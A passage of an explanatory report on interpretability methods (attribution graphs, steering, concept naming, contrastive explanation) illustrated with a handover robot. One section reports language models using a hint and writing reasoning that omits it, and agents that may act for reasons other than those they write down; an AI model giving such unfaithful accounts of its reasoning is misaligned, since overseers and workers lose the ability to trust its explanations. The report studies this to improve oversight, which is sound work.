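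Attribution graphs add arrows between such features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for part of a language model, made of sparse features that read from one layer and write to later ones. To build a graph for a single prompt, they hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which sets which earlier words each word draws information from. Each active feature then contributes to a later feature in proportion to its strength, and the arrow between them shows the size of the contribution. Error nodes represent whatever the features fail to capture. Finally, the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output.

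The substitute model's first choice of next word matched the original model's on about half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a commercial model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also leave out how the model computes where to direct its attention.

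Even a pruned graph can have far too many nodes to read, so the researchers group features that seem to mean the same thing into "supernodes" by hand. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the simplified graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the Texas node, because they made the change in the original model and not just in the substitute. But whoever groups the features decides what the nodes are, so each group needs its own test. A node called "glove", for instance, might combine features for yellow cloth and for human hands.

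### Interventions in robot policies

Most of this research concerns language models, but some robots now run on closely related networks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied two of these models, OpenVLA and π0, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They compared directions in the models' internal layers with the models' own vocabulary, and found some that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction of movement. Strengthening these internal directions while the robot ran changed how it moved, in simulation and on a real arm, without further training.

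The experiment shows that certain internal quantities can influence a robot's movements, but not that they explain an ordinary movement. Pushing hard on a "slow" direction may slow an arm even if the arm usually slows for some other reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant tests. Replacing a component's normal value with one from an altered input shows whether the behaviour needs that component. Restoring the normal value during a run on the altered input shows whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. To test whether the "slow" direction explains why the arm slowed on Tuesday, an engineer would replay Tuesday's images with that direction set to its value from a day when the arm kept its speed, and see whether the arm still slows.

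Steering also produces a list of influential directions, not a graph. It doesn't show what activated the "slow" direction, which a worker standing next to a slow robot wants to know.

### When several graphs pass the same test

The test can reject wrong graphs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one graph passes it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every candidate graph.

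In one search, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right output when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and on average there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates such as AND and OR. In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

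For example, a robot that hands over a part when exactly one of two workers holds out a glove might compute that condition as "at least one glove, but not both" or as "the left worker but not the right, or the right but not the left". Only the first version has an internal variable for "both gloves", but the robot releases the part in the same situations either way.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few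 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and keeping the right output after deleting the rest of the network is a weaker test than matching a graph's predictions under interventions. The 159 placements are stronger evidence because they all passed the interchange test perfectly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, go further. They allow any reversible map between a layer's activity and the graph's variables, where distributed alignment search allows only rotations. They then prove that any network matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

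- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer loses no information, every input produces a distinct state there. A flexible enough map can therefore match each state to its input and assign that state the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the map can yield a state that makes the later layers produce the predicted output.

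Consider the simpler handover robot, which releases a part whenever it sees a glove. Here is a perverse graph for it. One node, D, records whether the lamp and the glove differ, meaning that one is present or on while the other is not. The robot releases the part if D and the lamp differ. Working through the four cases shows that this graph always gives the right action:

| Lamp | Glove | D | D and lamp differ? | Action |
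|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | No | Yes | Release |
| On | No | Yes | No | Wait |
| Off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Off | No | No | No | Wait |

The graph has an arrow from the lamp to the decision, although the lamp makes no difference to what the robot does. If the robot's network met the assumptions, some map would give this graph a perfect interchange score. A worker could then hear that the robot had taken the lamp into account.

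Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size they tried, including two that could not do the task. It scored 100 per cent even on untrained models with random connection strengths. An untrained network has no algorithm for finding recipients, so the map must have supplied much of the solution.

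Despite the theorem, a flexible map can be hard to learn. In the task with pairs of shapes, one algorithm copied its first input into an internal variable, and it scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small for that algorithm.

### Narrowing the candidates

One reply is to allow only simple maps. With rotations or similar linear maps, the score for the recipient task rose during training, roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, while a powerful map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

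The restriction to linear maps also assumes that networks store variables linearly. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a large pretrained language model. However, they cite a small network, trained to repeat sequences, that stores symbols in onion-like layers that no rotation can separate. Robot networks that handle joint angles and contact forces could also store variables non-linearly, and a search limited to rotations might then miss a variable that the robot uses.

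*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts the ambiguity as unavoidable when comparing explanations. It argues that one algorithm can have many implementations and one circuit can have many interpretations, each at a different level of detail. It also concludes that researchers must restrict which maps they allow, because otherwise any two circuits with spare components would count as equivalent.

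Another check is to test the map on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, its score dropped sharply. A map that had found the model's own variable for word order should have worked on new names too. For the handover robot, an engineer could fit a map on recordings from one shift and test it on recordings with other workers, other lighting and crates in other places. This is probably the most useful of these checks for a factory, because the engineer doesn't need to know in advance how the network stores information. But the check isn't conclusive, because in other experiments the flexible maps did work on new examples, and Sutter and colleagues don't yet know why.

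Many of the competing circuits may also be different drawings of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which a language model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were. A program removed connections that seemed unimportant and kept the rest as the circuit. They obtained 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

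The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, so the model may not handle the groups differently. In all but the smallest models, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of words also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules with separate components, and the tests detected the difference.

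They also found that many circuit evaluations keep every connection from a selected component, even those the circuit excludes. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score can belong to a much larger graph than the one in the diagram.

Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents circuits for the same ability that are accurate, small and complete but have very little in common. It argues that each is still causally relevant, and proposes treating a behaviour as the product of many competing mechanisms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues for a similar standard, under which two circuits can count as doing the same thing even if they do it in different ways.

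Backup mechanisms are one reason for the disagreement. Suppose the handover robot has two groups of units that each detect a glove, and either is enough to trigger a release. If an engineer disables one group, the other still triggers the release, so testing each group separately would suggest that neither matters. The engineer has to disable both at once to find the cause, and a network with thousands of features has far too many pairs to test them all.

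The method used to disable a unit also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with giving them values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons. The paper also tested every subset of the neurons in a proposed circuit, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer, and less common when its confidence was high. If the same is true of robots, explanations will be least certain for borderline decisions, which are the ones people are most likely to ask about.

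How much this matters depends on what the graph is used for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support prediction and control. For the robot with two workers, both versions of the algorithm imply that one worker should lower a hand, so neither worker needs to know which version is correct. An engineer who wants to remove the variable for "both gloves" does need to know, because that variable may not exist. The difference also affects workers when two graphs make the same predictions for every recorded scene but different predictions for a new one, such as the first day with blue gloves.

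### Training an agent to act on its own reports

Roy and colleagues train the agent to provide a variable itself, so that nobody has to search for a hidden one. In their method, Causal Self-Talk, an agent regularly reports on its situation and learns to use the report when it acts. An experimenter can then change the report and see whether the behaviour changes too.

The test used a simulated building with five rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with a nonsense label such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent is told to touch the duck with a particular label. The ducks usually keep their labels between trials, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a shuffle, so the agent does best by remembering where each label was and updating its memory when it finds a change. Its report states which room each label is in.

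An ordinary decoder could produce such reports from the agent's memory, but changing them would have no effect, because nothing in the agent reads them. An obvious improvement is to feed the report back in:

m(t + 1) = f(x(t + 1), z(t), m(t))

where m is the agent's memory, x is what it observes and z is the report. Roy and colleagues found that this barely helped. The report contains nothing that isn't already in the memory, so the agent has no reason to learn to use it.

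Causal Self-Talk gives the agent a reason to use the report by sometimes replacing the agent's current memory m(t) with an earlier one. In the experiments, this was always m(0), the memory from the start of the episode, before the agent had seen any ducks. The report is then the agent's only source of information about what it has seen since. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals: earning as much reward as possible after the replacement, reconstructing the lost memory, and acting as the agent would have acted with its memory intact.

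To measure the effect, the researchers inserted a report that placed the required duck in a randomly chosen room, and recorded whether the agent went there next. The ordinary decoder had no influence, and feeding the report back raised the rate only slightly above chance. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially. When the labels changed on every trial and the researchers supplied the correct locations through the report, the agents could use that information to find the ducks. Reports written as short sentences worked less well than reports in a fixed code, possibly because each sentence covered only one duck. Training for reward gave the best results, and reconstructing the memory hardly worked with sentences.

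This tests a report much more strongly than asking whether it sounds right, but the researchers had to reset the agent's memory to m(0) whenever they inserted a report, which they list as a limitation. The test therefore shows that an agent will act on its report when it has forgotten everything else. In normal operation the agent's memory is intact, and the agent could be acting on that while the report has little effect. Suppose an engineer wiped the handover robot's memory and inserted "glove in view", and the robot then let go. The worker could not conclude that the robot had held on a minute earlier because of "no glove in view".

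The reports also need training data. Roy and colleagues trained the agent to describe the ducks by giving it their true locations, so someone had to choose those variables and know their values.

### Written reasoning as a rival

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. This takes far less work than extracting a graph, and the explanation is already in words. The text also becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence what the agent does next, much as the report can in Causal Self-Talk.

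But the agent that received its own report and ignored it shows that an agent may not act on the reasons it writes down. A model that writes "I cannot see a glove, so I will wait" may have decided to wait before it wrote anything, and for a different reason. Researchers have repeatedly found language models using a hint in a question and then writing reasoning that does not mention the hint.

An engineer can test a written reason in the same way as a node in a graph. If changing the sentence to "I can see a glove" makes the robot let go, the sentence affects the action. If the robot still waits, something else is making it wait. A sentence that passes this test may still be incomplete. For example, a robot could write that it sees a hand and act on that sentence every time, but write it only when the hand is in a yellow glove.

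## Putting internal variables into words

The robot in the last example uses the name "hand" for a variable that actually stands for a hand in a yellow glove. The variable does affect the robot's action, but its name misleads readers. A researcher who names the robot's variables can make the same mistake. Suppose interventions have confirmed that a quantity g inside the handover robot's network makes the robot release the part. The decision graph, image → g → H, is then correct, but the worker can't use it until someone can say what g stands for.

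The quantity g may be hard to put into words. It might rise for both yellow gloves and the yellow edge of a safety barrier, and so match two human concepts. The network might have one variable for gloves on the left of the image and another for gloves on the right, so that neither alone means "glove". Or g might track a combination of shadow, contrast and forearm angle that predicted the demonstrator's actions but has no name.

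Highlighting the part of an image that a network relied on doesn't show which property of that part it used. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) imagine a network that labels a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A heat map shows that the network relied on the car's pixels, but the network could have been responding to the presence of a car, the colour red or sportiness. These could lead to different labels for other pictures.

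### Scenes that separate two names

Suppose an engineer has recordings in which a yellow glove is in view exactly when a worker is ready. "Worker ready" and "yellow glove in view" then describe g equally well, and more recordings of the same kind won't help the engineer choose between them.

In *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues show why for linear models. Applied to the handover, such a model would be

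H = w_R·R + w_G·G

where R and G are 1 or 0 for readiness and the glove. If R and G are equal in every recording, any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the robot's actions perfectly. The weights could be 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or even 3 and −2. In general, if W is the true list of weights, then W + V fits just as well for every V that gives zero when multiplied by the recorded data. Here V is any pair of the form (a, −a). The different solutions make different predictions only when the correlation breaks. With a glove in view and no ready worker, the model's output is simply w_G.

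The engineer can use such crossed scenes to choose between names. The table shows how g should behave if each name were right.

| Scene | "Worker ready" | "Yellow glove in view" | "Something yellow in view" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready worker holds out a gloved hand | High | High | High |
| Nobody at the bench | Low | Low | Low |
| Ready worker with bare hands | High | Low | Low |
| Glove left on the bench, nobody there | Low | High | High |
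| Yellow rag on the bench, nobody there | Low | Low | High |

If g stays low for the bare hands and rises for the abandoned glove, "worker ready" is the wrong name for it. But the first four scenes don't distinguish yellow gloves from other yellow objects, so the engineer also needs the scene with the rag. Engineers can use crossed scenes to rule out a name, but they can only compare it with alternatives that somebody has thought of. An engineer who never considered rags would stop at the fourth row and tell the worker that the robot recognises gloves.

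### What it takes for a name to carry over

Marconato and colleagues try to define when a person can safely use their own name for a concept to label a machine's variable. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one concept, and a display of the machine's variables. If the person can work out which variable corresponds to a knob by turning it, they can give that variable the concept's name.

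In their definition, the machine's variables align with a person's concepts if each variable M_j has the form

M_j = μ_j(C_π(j), N_j)

where C_π(j) is the single concept that goes with variable j, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is a function that meets two conditions:

- As long as the concept stays fixed, M_j doesn't change, even if somebody forcibly changes the other concepts.
- On average, M_j either always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

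This resembles Lippe and colleagues' definition of identifiability, in which each recovered variable is an invertible function of one true variable. But it allows fewer functions, and the concepts belong to a person, who may divide up the world differently from the process that produced the images.

Let v be the visible fraction of the glove, from 0 to 1, and b the brightness of the room. A machine variable equal to v + 0.5b violates the first condition, because turning up the lights changes it even if the glove stays where it is. A variable equal to 4v(1 − v) meets the first condition, because it depends only on the glove. It violates the second because it is 0 when the glove is hidden, 1 when the glove is half covered and 0 again when the glove is in full view. The name "glove in view" would therefore be wrong when the glove is fully visible. A variable equal to v² meets both conditions.

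The first condition is especially important when one concept causes another. At the bench, making the worker ready usually brings a glove into view, so g rises. An engineer who varied only readiness might therefore name g "worker ready". To apply the definition, the engineer has to keep the glove on its hook while the worker gets ready and stops being ready. If g doesn't change, it isn't tracking readiness. The engineer then moves the glove in and out of view while the worker's readiness stays the same.

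Names also lead people to expect certain arrows between variables. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a hot piece of metal, whose temperature affects its colour. A machine's causal model might have one variable that matches temperature and another that matches colour, but no arrow between them. A person who changed the temperature in that model would wrongly expect the colour to change. Similarly, a robot's belief graph might have well-named nodes for the lamp and the worker's readiness but no arrow between them. If the worker asked what would happen if the bulb burnt out, the graph would imply that readiness stays the same. Checking each name separately would not reveal the missing arrow.

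Whether a variable is readable also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. An engineer may want to know that g responds to saturated yellow regions above a certain size, while the worker may need only "your glove". An explanation can use clear names and still be unfaithful, as "You were not ready" showed.

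The match doesn't have to be perfect. Marconato and colleagues accept small differences in meaning and require alignment only for the concepts and values that appear in explanations. In 2023 they knew of no suitable way to measure the match for concepts that influence one another, as readiness and the glove do.

### Naming variables after training

One way to find a named concept in a trained network is to train a probe, which works like the decoder that detected the lamp. Marconato and colleagues describe a well-known version, TCAV, which trains a linear classifier for each concept on labelled examples. Each classifier gives a direction in a layer's activity, and TCAV then estimates how much a change along that direction affects the network's output.

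But the name of a probe comes from whoever labelled the examples. With the rates from the earlier handover example, a probe for "worker ready" could be right in 80 per cent of ordinary scenes by detecting only the glove, but it would then be wrong in every crossed scene. Including crossed scenes in the probe's training data would help, but somebody has to stage and label them.

The number of labels needed can grow quickly with the number of concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider a network whose variables mix a person's concepts in a complicated but reversible way. Even if the concepts are yes-or-no properties that don't influence one another, untangling ℓ of them may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. If the variables already align with the concepts, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to identify the matching variable. Ten concepts would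 then need roughly ten examples, compared with up to 1,024 if the variables mix them.

Researchers can avoid choosing the concepts in advance by looking for regularities in the network's activity, for example with sparse autoencoders, and naming them afterwards. There are usually too many for people to name by hand, so language models do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced an influential version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It works in three steps:

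1. A language model reads passages of text, together with a record of how active one unit was at each word, and writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
2. A language model receives only the description and predicts how active the unit will be on other passages.
3. The program compares the predictions with the real activity. The more closely they follow each other, the higher the description's score.

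"Language models can explain neurons in language models" uses GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 then predicts each neuron's activity from its description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activity, with 1 being perfect. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Later work uses the same procedure on features from sparse autoencoders.

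However, a wrong description can still score high on ordinary examples. If g tracks the glove perfectly, predictions based on "worker ready" would have a correlation of 0.6 with g at the same handover rates, so a better label could beat it. But suppose g responds to anything yellow, and a glove appears in 50 of 100 test scenes while a yellow rag without a glove appears in only one. Predictions based on "yellow glove in view" would then have a correlation of 0.98 with g, and their one mistake would be the scene in which the robot drops a gearbox onto the rag. A scoring program would catch this error if it generated crossed scenes, but might miss it if it sampled more of the factory's recordings instead.

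Another approach is to train a language model to describe internal activity directly. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train on examples where they know what the observed model has just read, so they can supply the right answers to questions about its activity. A person can then ask questions in ordinary language instead of reading a list of labels. But for a variable like g, nobody has the right answer to train on. A describer that has learned how people usually talk about handovers might well answer "the worker is ready", so its answers need the same crossed-scene tests as any other label.

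### Words a model is ready to say

The methods above attach words to a network from outside. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead look for words that the network itself is ready to use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they study Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer ℓ and position t, it holds a long list of numbers, h_ℓ,t. A small change in this list affects the numbers in the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The lens averages the size and direction of these effects:

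J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The model already has a matrix, W_U, that converts the numbers in its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying both to the activity at some layer gives

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging is there to separate a general readiness to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context.

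Some of the words the lens shows appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on. When they gave the model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection", although the model didn't necessarily write any of them.

The researchers also intervened by giving the model a passage in Spanish and replacing its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. These changes are much better evidence that the name is right than a list of high-scoring words, because they show that the model uses the representation as it should use "Spanish" in several different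 questions.

But when the model only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The representation named "Spanish" determined what the model said about the language but not which language it wrote in. Citing this representation to explain why the model was writing in Spanish would therefore have been wrong, even though the name fit.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, emphasise how selective these representations are. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the original research, report that the representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer and include about 25 active concepts at a time, which may amount to only about six distinct ideas. The representations exclude routine information,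 such as the number of characters in a line, unless the task calls for it. Suppressing the strongest ones impaired flexible reasoning but left most basic abilities intact. The commentaries also include an independent replication of some of the findings by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, using a model whose weights are public.

This selectivity is a problem for a worker who wants to know about a robot's habits. Releasing a part when a glove appears could easily be routine processing, which the lens would mostly miss. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might find "glove" but not "yellow glove in the lower half of the image". Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, and they regard the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

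The lens also needs an output vocabulary. The handover robot can only release or wait, so the lens would describe g as "release". This is true but doesn't help a worker who wants to know what triggers the release. A robot that runs on a language model might give the lens more words, but they would still need testing against what the robot does.

### Building the names in

Engineers can require a network to use readable variables instead of searching for them after training. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network converts the image into values for named concepts, and a simple final step calculates the decision from those values alone. Marconato and colleagues describe the usual explanation as a list of pairs (w_j, m_j), where m_j is the value of a concept and w_j is its weight in the decision. A handover robot might give "glove in view" a weight of 3 and "path clear" a weight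 of 2, and release the part when the total exceeds 4. If the glove is hidden, the total is at most 2, and the robot waits because it can't see the glove.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a value can contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. In an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network learned to predict the shape and size of a white figure from images fully labelled with both. The figure was always in the centre of these images. A second program then used only the two predictions to judge whether a figure was closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. It did better than chance, even though a figure's shape and size are unrelated to its position.

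Leakage could make the handover explanation misleading too. Suppose "glove in view" is 0.95 when the worker faces the robot and 0.85 when the worker looks away. The final step could use this difference to release parts only to workers who are facing the robot. The explanation would mention the glove but not the worker's gaze. Some researchers attribute leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous numbers. Marconato and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is a value that depends on something other than its concept, and they prove that aligned variables can't leak. GlanceNets is the only concept-based model they know of that is explicitly trained for alignment. It also gives no answer when an image contains concepts that weren't in its training data. But it needs a moderate number of labels, and it aligns its variables with the factors that produced the images, which may not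 be the user's concepts.

A plain bottleneck treats the concepts as a list, with no arrows between them. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) add the arrows with a network that computes each concept from its parents in a causal graph and reaches its answer through that graph. A person who notices a wrong intermediate concept can correct it, and the correction carries through to the concepts that depend on it. Dominici and colleagues report that the models generalise as well as ordinary opaque networks, so the graph need not reduce accuracy. The method requires a suitable set of concepts and labels to train them. If the list for the bench left out gaze, information about gaze would either be missing from the network or leak into another concept.

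*Language Agents Meet Causality*, by Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2025), connects a language model to a causal model of the environment learned from images. The program links the causal model's variables to expressions in ordinary language, so the language model can describe an action in words and receive a prediction of its outcome in words. This system planned better than language models alone, especially over longer sequences of actions. Its variables are easy to read because somebody linked them to words, but they describe the environment, so they explain a choice only if the language model actually used the simulated outcomes to make it.

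### Asking people to supply the graph or the cues

A person can also draw the graph. *A Human-Centered Approach for Bootstrapping Causal Graph Creation* (Tram, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2024) describes a way for an operator to build one in augmented reality. The operator wears a headset that displays nodes and arrows above a real workbench, and uses hand gestures to add, remove or adjust them. The demonstration used a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. People chose the graph's ten variables, which included the state of the gripper, the object's weight, size, texture and rigidity, and whether the attempt succeeded.

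The robot uses the graph to plan its movements and notifies the operator when an attempt fails. If it drops a cordless drill but handles everything else well, the operator can change the value for the drill's weight and see whether the robot does better. If it doesn't, the operator can try another property. Tram and colleagues warn that the real cause, such as a gripper that doesn't suit the drill's shape, might be missing from the graph.

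The names are clear, as with the expert-chosen nodes in CausalXRL, but the robot's vision system may respond to something the graph leaves out. Tram and colleagues present the system as preliminary and report no user study or measure of the graph's accuracy. The graph also has to be drawn by someone who understands the task well enough to identify its causes.

CIVIL requires less of the teacher, who sticks small printed markers on important objects and says which objects matter while demonstrating the task. In an experiment with a coffee machine, attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. Training has two phases. In the first, the program blacks out everything except the objects the teacher indicated and trains the robot on what remains. Some of the robot's internal features must match the markers' positions, while the others can capture anything useful in the visible parts of the image.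 In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same features from the full image, so the robot can later work without markers or spoken hints.

Dai and colleagues tested this by changing which objects appeared together. In one task, a real robot arm had to stir a pan of vegetables or scoop a pan of meat. During training, a tomato can was always present with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat, but these pairings no longer held during testing. In another task, the robot had to press a red button that had always been in front of a yellow cup during training. Across all four tasks, robots trained with CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than those trained with either of two other methods. One of those methods used images in which the relevant object was marked, but its robots still succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues suspect that these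 robots also learned from the rest of the image and often lost sight of the object when the gripper touched it.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

They also asked ten students to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each student had five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. Using markers and speech took time, so the average number of demonstrations fell from about 11 to about 9. The researchers then pooled the students' data and trained robots on samples of equal duration, with 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for ordinary behavioural cloning. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77 per cent of tests and behavioural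 cloning in about 40 per cent, so a few seconds of explanation helped more than two additional demonstrations. But the result comes from nine test scenes and three training runs for each method, and eight of the ten students had worked with robots before.

These results suggest that human concepts can improve a robot's performance when demonstrations are scarce, but they don't show that people can interpret the trained robot's features. The features that match marker positions have an obvious meaning. The rest are unlabelled numbers, although they should depend mainly on objects the teacher named. Dai and colleagues also note that a teacher may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one.

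Naming an object removes misleading cues elsewhere in the scene, but not misleading properties of the object itself. If the handover robot's teacher says "watch my hand", the program will black out the lamp and the crate but not the yellow glove on the hand, so the robot can still learn to respond to yellow. To prevent this, the teacher would also have to demonstrate with bare hands.

### Concepts that people don't have yet

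Some useful variables may have no counterpart in human vocabulary. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such variables in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for concepts, in the form of directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another version of the program could learn it from examples and it appeared more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

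Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, although they had to learn each concept from examples, without a name or definition. Four players are too few to establish how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice, but the study suggests that people can understand a machine's concepts even when those concepts are unfamiliar.

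Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving such concepts names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so explanations need new words. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. They demonstrate the idea by adding words to a language model's vocabulary and training the model to connect each one with a concept. One new word controls the length of its answers and another makes them more varied. The demonstration shows that people can use a new word to direct a model, but it doesn't test whether they can learn what a model means by a word for one of its own concepts.

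Marconato and colleagues instead treat an explanation as communication with a particular person, so the machine's variables should match the concepts that person already has. In their example, most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they manage very well with the concept of "redness", an effect of those processes. A worker may likewise be better off with a familiar approximation than with an exact account of what the network computes.

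The approximation has to be good enough for the decisions people base on it, though. Suppose g tracks a blend of shadow, contrast and forearm angle. The nearest familiar word might be "ready", and a worker who trusted it would be wrong whenever g and readiness differed. Twenty pictures and an invented word could convey g more accurately, but a temporary worker who may be at the bench for only a week has much less time to learn them than grandmasters, who spend their lives studying chess positions. The word could also become obsolete when engineers retrained the robot, because the new network might not contain the same variable.

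New words therefore make most sense for concepts that last, that people will use often, and that convey something no existing word does. An engineer's description of a recurring fault might qualify. For the worker, it would usually be better to retrain the robot to respond to something that already has a name, such as an open hand or a glance towards the part. The retrained robot might perform worse if the unnamed blend predicts readiness better than hands and glances do. The engineer could check by running both versions in the same scenes, including the crossed ones, and counting the dropped parts.

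## Choosing the part of the graph that answers a coworker's question

Suppose the engineers have the handover robot's decision graph, have confirmed it by intervention, and have given every node a name the worker understands. The worker asks, "Why did you wait?" The robot waited because the glove was out of sight, but also because the camera points where it does, the engineers trained the network on certain recordings, and the power was on. A causal graph can include all of these causes, so showing the worker the whole diagram wouldn't answer the question. An explanation picks out the one or two that the worker needs.

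Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and drew four main findings. People ask contrastive questions about why one event happened rather than another, and Miller calls the event that did not happen the foil. They expect a small selection of causes, not all of them. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. When they explain something themselves, they adapt the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

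The robot at the bench illustrates the third finding. With the rates used earlier, a glove is in view half the time, so the robot waits in half of all handovers. A worker who asks why it waited would not accept "I wait half the time" as a reason, even though it is accurate.

### One graph, two contrasts

Suppose the robot can also put a part down in a tray. Its decision graph now has three nodes with arrows to the action: g for a glove in view, e for an empty tray, and t for the number of seconds it has held the part. The rule is:

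- hand over the part if g = 1
- put it down if g = 0, e = 1 and t ≥ 30
- wait otherwise

The robot is waiting with the part, which it has been holding for 12 seconds. The tray is empty, and a crate hides the worker's glove. The worker could be comparing waiting with either of two alternatives, or foils.

| Question | Smallest change that would give the other action | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you wait rather than hand me the part? | g from 0 to 1 | "I could not see your glove." |
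| Why did you wait rather than put the part down? | t from 12 to 30 | "I have held it for only 12 seconds, and I put parts down after 30." |

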